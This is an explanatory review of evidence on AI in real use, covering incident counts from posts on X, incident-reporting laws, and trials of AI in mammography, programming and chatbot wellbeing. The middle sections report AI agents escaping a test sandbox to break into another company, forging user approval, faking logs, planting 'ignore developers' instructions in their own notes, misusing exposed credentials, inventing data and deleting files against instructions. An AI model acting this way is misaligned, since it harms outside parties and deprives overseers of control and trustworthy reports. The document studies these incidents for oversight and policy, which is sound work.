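The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same months, from 4,888 to 177,000. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but payments seem to have grown about as fast as everything else. The counts therefore don't show that developers were turning to payments in particular, though regulators still have reason to care because agents now have far more ways to move money. Stein also finds that high-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than a curve fitted across all occupations would predict. But that curve explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, which means many occupations must lie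 far from it.

Tool counts will probably become less informative. If an agent uses a payment server, an observer can guess the agent's purpose, but an agent with a browser could be paying a bill or reading the news. Stein expects the counts to reveal less about particular industries as general-purpose tools spread, and to stop being useful if agents start writing their own tools as needed. Observers could instead track the "skills" that developers publish, which are workflows that combine tools for a specific job.

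### Searching X for scheming

Tool counts can't show whether agents behave well. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for evidence of bad behaviour in posts on X. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, and the AI Security Institute funded the project.

Before the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, evidence of scheming came mostly from experiments, which critics called artificial. The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that a model pursues something its users or developers don't want and hides what it is doing. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may have only one of these two elements. This can include an agent that deletes files against instructions and openly admits doing so. Their totals therefore include many incidents that aren't scheming in the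 strict sense.

They reduced millions of posts to a few hundred incidents in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, used words that suggested scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. A cheap model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 reports remained.
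3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than an ordinary one. The model's instructions were to pick the lower score when in doubt, and 895 reports scored 5 or more.
4. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. If the researchers had required a score of at least 6, they would have reported 182 incidents, so the total depends heavily on the threshold. The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python library. When Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which didn't explicitly ask for such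 an attack.

To remove duplicates, Shaffer Shane and colleagues grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that mentioned the same product and type of action within 60 days if their texts overlapped enough. They then reviewed every group of three or more posts. One story, about an agent that kept deleting someone's emails after she told it to stop, accounted for 112 posts and therefore 111 of the 197 duplicates they removed. The researchers made some mistakes in the review. They counted five posts about Replit, a coding service, as five incidents, although they describe two of them as later reports of events already in the group and a third as a round-up. Mistakes on that scale would barely change the total.

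Errors in scoring could matter more. Two experts scored 52 posts by hand, and their agreement was 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus, the best of nine models. That's encouraging, but choosing the best model and measuring its accuracy on the same 52 posts makes it look better than it is. The test is also too small to detect rare errors. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to 1 in 1,000 of the 183,420 reports, it would produce about 180 false reports, a fifth of the 895. Experts could check this better by rescoring a random sample of the 895.

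### Correcting the growth for use

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Reports that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, so incidents went from about 0.2% of these reports to 0.6%. This is good evidence that the increase isn't just scoring error, because a constant error rate would have produced only 1.7 times as many false incidents. A general rise in complaints didn't cause the increase either, since posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction grew only 1.3-fold.

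But the number of reports measures how much people post about AI misbehaving, not how much they use agents, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say plainly that their method can't measure exposure. The count of incidents is roughly the product of three things:

incidents counted = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents that users post

The growth in incidents per unit of use is therefore 4.9 divided by the growth in use, and again by the growth in the share of incidents that users post. The growth figures in the first two columns below are invented.

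| Growth in agent use | Growth in share posted | Change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.9 times as many |
| 2-fold | None | 2.5 times as many |
| 3-fold | None | 1.6 times as many |
| 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.1 times as many |
| 5-fold | None | About the same |
| 5-fold | 1.5-fold | About a third fewer |

Real use certainly grew. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Stein's download figures allow a rough estimate for agents more broadly. Monthly downloads of MCP servers rose from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. A steady pace would mean 4.9-fold growth every four months, which happens to match the growth in incidents. But growth had probably slowed by then, because total downloads were nearly twice what a steady pace would have produced. A curve that fits the total by slowing over time gives roughly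 a doubling over the four months.

If use grew between two and five times, and users were no more likely than before to post the incidents they saw, then incidents per unit of use stayed about the same or rose by up to 2.5-fold. That range is uncertain because downloads are a loose proxy for use. Agents may well have started misbehaving more often during those months, but a 4.9-fold rise in reported incidents isn't enough to show that they did.

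### The count in summer 2026

The centre has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. In late August, news reports such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported that incidents had almost doubled between June and July. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July and a total of 1,664 by 9 August.

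Much of the near-doubling from June to July is due to a low count in June. Incidents rose from an average of 5.3 a day in June to 9.9 in July, about the same as the 10.0 a day that the original study found in its last month, in late winter. The Observatory recorded its highest rate in the 30 days to 7 August, with 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day, but this was only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Agent use very likely grew by more than 8% in those five months, so incidents per unit of use were probably lower in August than in March, unless users had become less inclined to post or the search had begun to miss more cases.

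A rising share of serious incidents is better evidence of a change in AI behaviour than a rising count. If use doubles and nothing else changes, minor and serious incidents should both double, leaving the serious share the same. Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that most of the Observatory's cases did no major harm, but that a growing share were more serious, especially for deception. However, the share could also rise because users stop posting minor incidents once they have seen many of them.

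Counts from different organisations aren't comparable because each organisation counts different things. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies heavily on news articles. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) treats the Observatory's whole July total as a single entry. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It had 44 cases, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and deception.

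### Fakes, errors and attention

Anyone can fake a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their scoring instructions filter out jokes, scams and promotional posts, where fakes are most likely, and ask the model to judge whether the evidence is plausible. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report their own reactions to medicines. Regulators learn from these reports even though they can't verify every one. The filter probably removes crude fakes, but a model can't recognise a careful fake from the image alone. Links to shared conversations are much harder to fake, and the researchers want to rely on them more. Fakes could explain the growth only if they increased faster than genuine reports, which seems unlikely but possible.

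Telling scheming from incompetence is harder. The researchers told the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they concede that the most harmful incidents may still have been errors. Claude Code deleted a company's entire production system, including two and a half years of student submissions, and Google's Antigravity wiped a user's whole drive after being told to clear the cache. Both agents may have misunderstood what the user wanted. A model's written reasoning doesn't prove intent, since it doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, and the researchers advise extra caution with incidents that depend on it.

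Models' confessions deserve similar caution. In several incidents, a model confessed to a motive after the user confronted it. One said it had faked results so that the user would stop being angry. A sycophantic model may invent a motive when a user accuses it. Evidence of what an agent did, such as a log of it changing its own permissions, is more convincing than its explanation.

Viral stories could also inflate the count by prompting other people to look through their own logs and post what they find. Removing duplicates doesn't correct for this, though it does prevent 112 posts about the same deleted emails from counting as 112 incidents. The matplotlib story spread in mid-February, early in the month with the most incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the slower growth in screened reports to check for the effect of public attention, but they accept that users may also have become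 better at posting convincing evidence, which would raise the number of posts scoring 5 or more without any change in the models. Comparing the share of posts with full transcripts at the start and end of the study would help test this.

The data also all comes from one platform, X. The researchers acknowledge that people on X are more likely than most to work in technology or follow AI closely, and they expect to find more incidents on Reddit and GitHub. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the Observatory's 2026 cases, and that the Observatory still relied on X in August. Problems in hospitals or schools, where staff may not recognise what they are seeing or be free to share it, would mostly go uncounted. The Observatory is surely right that its count is too low, but that doesn't show whether the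 true number of incidents is rising.

### What the posts can establish

Despite these objections, a well-documented case can show that a behaviour happens outside the laboratory. In one incident, Claude wrote a message approving the deployment of a website, deployed the site, and then told the user that the message had come from them. In another, Google's Gemini was restricted to planning but reportedly started a second agent that had permission to change files. The IT之家 report describes similar cases in the summer data, including an agent that imitated its user's writing style to fake an order to delete a folder of source code. Researchers could test whether agents forge approval more often when a rule requires human approval, and companies could search their own records to find out how often it happens.

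Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no cases of models deliberately underperforming on tests or pretending to be aligned during training, which is unsurprising because the posts were about everyday use. But they found several cases in which a model mistook a real conversation for a test, the reverse of evaluation awareness. In one, Gemini dismissed a genuine request in its written reasoning as a test or a role-play set in 2025. If models often make this mistake, some of the behaviour that developers observe in real use may be how models act when they think they are being tested.

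## Incident reports from developers, testers and the public

A screenshot on X rarely contains enough information for engineers to fix the problem it shows. If a user posts that an AI agent deleted her folder, the engineers need to know which version of the model was running, what the agent had permission to change, and what happened in the minutes before. They also need to know what she lost, how she found out, why the agent did it, and what the company has changed since. A useful incident report covers all of this because each detail can point to a different remedy. If every deletion involves the same version, a recent update is the likely cause. If the agent could change folders it didn't need, narrower permissions may be an easier fix than retraining. If the company learned of the deletion only from the user's complaint, it has probably missed others.

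SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers' incident reports to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers don't have to explain the cause or the correction.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If an agent tries to delete a client's folder and a permission check blocks it, engineers learn about the same behaviour that a real deletion would have revealed, and they also learn which safeguard worked. Organisations distinguish near misses from incidents in different ways. In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance that counts an agent's breach of its operator's controls as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident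 Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Under that guidance, a near miss is an event that stopped short of a breach but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent escapes its limits but does no damage, the escape is therefore an incident under the guidance, but would be a near miss under a rule that counts only harm.

### News databases, companies and public agencies

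The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event into one entry. Like the OECD's news-based monitor, it can cover any company and any kind of harm, including harms that a developer would rather not publicise. Both are therefore useful for learning what kinds of failure exist and whom they hurt. But journalists seldom have an agent's logs, so entries often lack the agent's version, permissions and exact sequence of actions. News coverage also misses most of what happens inside AI companies.

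Developers have the logs, but when disclosure is voluntary they choose which incidents to publish. Laws can require them to report others, but usually only those above a high threshold, and often in confidence. For example, California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information.

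Members of the public can also report incidents, but the California office can choose whether to review their reports, while it must review those from developers. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* invites outsiders to report ways that attackers can hijack its agents, provided the hijacking works at least half the time. This threshold helps engineers reproduce the fault, but it excludes attacks that work only 1% of the time, which could still be useful to an attacker who can try thousands of times.

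### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that was meant to be closed. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

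OpenAI's first effective alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers, and flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. Investigators linked this activity to the agents the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

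OpenAI had relevant evidence about six weeks before the intrusion, but that evidence didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and using the internet without permission. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know how significant those messages were. Staff closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests.

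OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is probably right, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a different incident in future.

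In response, OpenAI quarantined the main model involved, paused one stage of training on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above a certain capability use tools in that stage of training or in tests. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

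Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, studied the models' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore couldn't establish what OpenAI knew in May or whether it should have stopped the tests. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation.

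The cause is also in dispute. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, blamed both weak internal controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Nine days later, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic urged other laboratories to search their records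 too. This is good evidence that one company's report can help others, since Anthropic already had the transcripts but had not noticed the incidents.

Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000, but this rate is misleading because a model could reach a real company only in tests with a live connection, and there may have been far fewer of those. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and identified four models that had reached the internet, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Dividing by 481 million would make the problem look thousands of times rarer, even though the risk in the faulty tests was the same.

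Another incident became public only because outsiders found it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The day after the researchers published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

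OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which often involve other organisations, have no fixed deadline, though the company may issue an early notice. Employees who think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them. Each published report should describe what happened, how staff discovered it, any harm and what OpenAI will do next.

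The company released six cases with the framework:

- An unreleased model added instructions to the summaries it used to continue its work, including directions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions into its summaries to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looking for earnings figures used an exposed API key without authorisation, then made up the figures when it still couldn't find them.
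- Models twice uploaded files to public websites, without asking the user, to get a citation or image-search results.
- Models in separate training samples exchanged answers through an internal software store.
- Agents with instructions to use only local files shared a workbook through public file-hosting sites.

OpenAI warned that the incidents it released are individual cases and don't indicate how often its models misbehave. It also described them as an initial set rather than a full account of what it knew, according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour*. Both warnings are justified, since the company chose which cases to release.

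The six cases are more useful as descriptions of behaviour that other developers can look for. In three, models passed information through unapproved channels, and in two, they altered their own working notes.

The deadlines are weakest for the most serious events. Varghese reported in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face intrusion on the slowest track. An incident can also go undiscovered for longer than any of the deadlines. The two uploads to public sites happened in October and January. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered the one involving a list of lakes on 25 May and disclosed the incident 16 weeks later.

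Anthropic's disclosures in October had the same problem. In one test, Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. In July another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, but almost all of it came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery would barely have shortened it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic called the impact of such incidents minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

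### Failures in tests and failures in public use

All these incidents began in training, testing or internal work, but Hugging Face, the State Department and the Philadelphia police had not agreed to take part in a test. Whether the model was available to customers makes little difference to the people affected, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the same model will do for customers.

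OpenAI measured part of that difference. After the intrusion, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting hacking tasks. The rate of such compromises could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A failure that occurs in 10% of test runs without them might therefore occur in fewer than 0.1% of runs with them. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users but less so for open-weight models, because whoever runs those models decides which protections to keep.

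Test incidents can still suggest what to look for in public use. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages during the intrusion. Agents may be most likely to break rules when they can't finish a job within them. Companies could check this by searching usage records for sessions in which an agent repeatedly failed. The visa applications fit this pattern, since they began with a form that wouldn't load.

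Incidents in public products are better than tests for finding conditions that no tester imagined, such as unusual files, vague instructions and interference from other software. A developer that receives a good report can rebuild those conditions in a test, run it thousands of times and measure how often the failure recurs. Tests also leave complete transcripts that staff can search more freely than customers' conversations.

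### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents. Illinois has adopted a law similar to California's. New York's deadline and start date below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
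| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

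The Hugging Face intrusion didn't trigger California's SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or stealing a model's parameters and the other from losing control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Public accounts of the intrusion describe nothing close to these harms.

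The fourth kind, which is less clear-cut, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer. METR published that finding more than two weeks after Snow spoke. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the fourth definition applied, but would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

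A broader rule might have produced a useful warning. If California had required developers to report unauthorised internet access during tests, OpenAI's 15-day deadline, counted from its first observation in late May, would have fallen around 10 June, a month before the intrusion. The report would have helped only if the team that saw the activity had recognised its importance, but a legal duty would have given the company a reason to train staff to do so.

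OpenAI notified the EU authorities. It has signed the code of practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and an attack on another company seems to fit that category. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the wiki posts don't clearly fit any of the categories.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which would include the Hugging Face intrusion but probably not the wiki posts, the visa applications or the false police tip. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans,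 according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The federal government began building its own incident-reporting process in October. The White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the War Department, in charge of designing a way to report them. The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency published the guidance that distinguishes incidents from near misses. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and find the underlying cause before restarting a system. The guidance is voluntary, and the reporting process was still being developed when Hoefer wrote in early November.

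The agencies' definition is much broader than California's and would cover the Hugging Face intrusion whether or not it caused harm. It is harder to apply to the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, because Claude was following instructions to attack targets it had been told were simulated. The definition also excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in a web page. That exclusion helps researchers who study models' own tendencies, but a company with a public product has to watch for both kinds of incident.

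### Proposals and objections

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that existing laws brought none of the summer's incidents to light. The public learned of them from AI companies, a company their agents had breached, independent researchers and government testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, which had an incident of its own in July. GovAI recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and events during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and follow-up checks that developers fix the causes and share the lessons.

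Independent investigation would probably have been most useful in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI set the limits of the outside review. GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. Hugging Face knew about the attack by 16 July but learned whose agents were responsible only when OpenAI came forward. A criminal group using an open-weight model would not have come forward.

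Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law will miss many dangerous agents because it identifies the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. A smaller model with access to a company's payment system may do more damage than a larger one that can only chat. They would base the rules on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting it works in. For open-weight models, they also want reports from organisations further along the supply chain, which could include companies that host models or build agents from them.

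Their main example is a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026, in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread between devices. The demonstration did not show that anyone had released such a worm, but it supports their case because a reporting system that depends on the developer could not detect one. Victims and hosting companies would have to report what they saw, often without knowing which model was involved.

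Extending the duty to so many organisations strengthens the objection that reporting is burdensome. OpenAI needed five weeks and outside security advisers to publish its full account of the Hugging Face intrusion, and a small company that builds a scheduling agent couldn't do anything similar. Regulators can reduce this burden by asking for a brief initial notice and requiring a full investigation only in serious cases. SB 53 already lets developers amend their first report. Matias and Zhang also want shared infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

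Companies may also fear that a candid report will help someone sue or prosecute them. Hoefer notes that the details most useful for preventing another incident, such as what engineers knew and when, are also the ones a plaintiff would want. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and honestly. US aviation has long had a similar arrangement. Pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if pilots report them within ten days. AI companies are less sympathetic than individual pilots, and a broad safe harbour could let them escape responsibility by confessing. One solution would be to bar the report itself from being used in court but let plaintiffs prove the same facts with other evidence.

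The hardest objection to near-miss reporting is that it could produce too many reports. Suppose an agent service handles 10 million sessions a day and a safeguard blocks something improper in 1 session in 10,000. A rule that covered every near miss would produce 1,000 reports a day from one company, and officials could easily overlook the few that mattered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, counts how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine safety-critical industries, treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices, so a regulator can use both. Developers could file individual reports when an agent gets past a control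 or when only luck prevents harm, and report routine blocked actions as monthly totals. If they also reported the number of sessions, outsiders could calculate how often actions are blocked.

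## Trials and field studies of AI in real use

Incident reports and usage records describe what happened when people used AI, but not what would have happened to the same people without it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers over 398,707 ChatGPT conversations. Most signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support, appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear sign that voice draws people into emotional talk. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

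Any comparison between people who use a system and people who don't mixes two things:

observed difference = effect of the AI + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose heavy chatbot users score 0.4 points higher than light users on a loneliness scale, but already scored 0.3 points higher before they first used a chatbot. The AI would then account for only 0.1 points of the difference. Usage records rarely show how lonely people were beforehand. Random assignment makes the initial difference between groups zero on average, because it doesn't depend on how lonely anyone is. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the sample grows.

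### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest of these trials tested how far a hospital can safely reduce human checking. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest were each read by one. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Their main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. If the software had led radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, many of those tumours would have been diagnosed as interval cancers.

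There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (roughly 82 women versus 93). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. The trial therefore narrowly met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The cancer news site ecancer reported that AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%, which the trial didn't establish.

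Other results were clearer. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI cut reading work by 44.2%. About two thirds of the improvement in the share of cancers caught comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and a third from the uncertain drop in cancers diagnosed later. Some of the extra cancers could be tumours that would never have caused harm, but these probably don't explain most of the improvement, because it appeared for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue.

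This is good evidence that a hospital can drop the second reader for most scans. It isn't evidence about dropping the remaining reader, or about whether radiologists will rely on the software more after five years of using it. A larger German study of 463,094 women also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 compared with 5.7, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. But that study wasn't randomised, so if radiologists used the software more on certain kinds of scan, that could explain some of the difference.

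### Programmers who felt faster

METR studies programmers partly because AI that speeds up programming could also speed up AI research. Its study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), therefore tested how much AI helps developers with real work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Randomising tasks instead of people allowed each developer's work with AI to be compared with their own work without it, which helps when there are only 16 developers. Because the tasks were fixed beforehand, AI couldn't look productive merely by generating longer code.

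Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output or sitting idle.

The slowdown applied to particular tools, mostly an editor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and to people who knew their code unusually well. Trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior staff, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). The gap between perception and measurement is probably the more lasting finding, because companies still rely on staff to say how much AI helps. When METR surveyed people in 2026 about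 AI's value to their work, its own employees reported the smallest gains of any subgroup, and METR suspects they had the earlier result in mind.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
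| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI cuts three of them to 15 minutes but doesn't help with the others. AI saves her 22.5% of her time, but if she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will find no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

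METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. Researchers have since tried to estimate the gain without a trial. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. This estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

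The research group Epoch AI points out another problem with estimates from finished work: without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different. If an agent takes an hour to make a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand, it saves 19 hours only if someone would have made the dashboard anyway.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. A programmer who understands less of the code is less likely to catch an agent's mistakes, so an agent could look successful in a trial that measures only time even though it weakens human oversight.

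### Chatbots and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined a trial with field data to study the wellbeing of ChatGPT users. OpenAI's classifiers covered more than 3 million conversations, and the researchers looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Even among these users, most rarely showed signs of emotional use, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers couldn't tell from the records whether ChatGPT had made these people more dependent or something else in their lives had changed.

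In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's psychosocial effects depend on how people communicate with it and what they discuss. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

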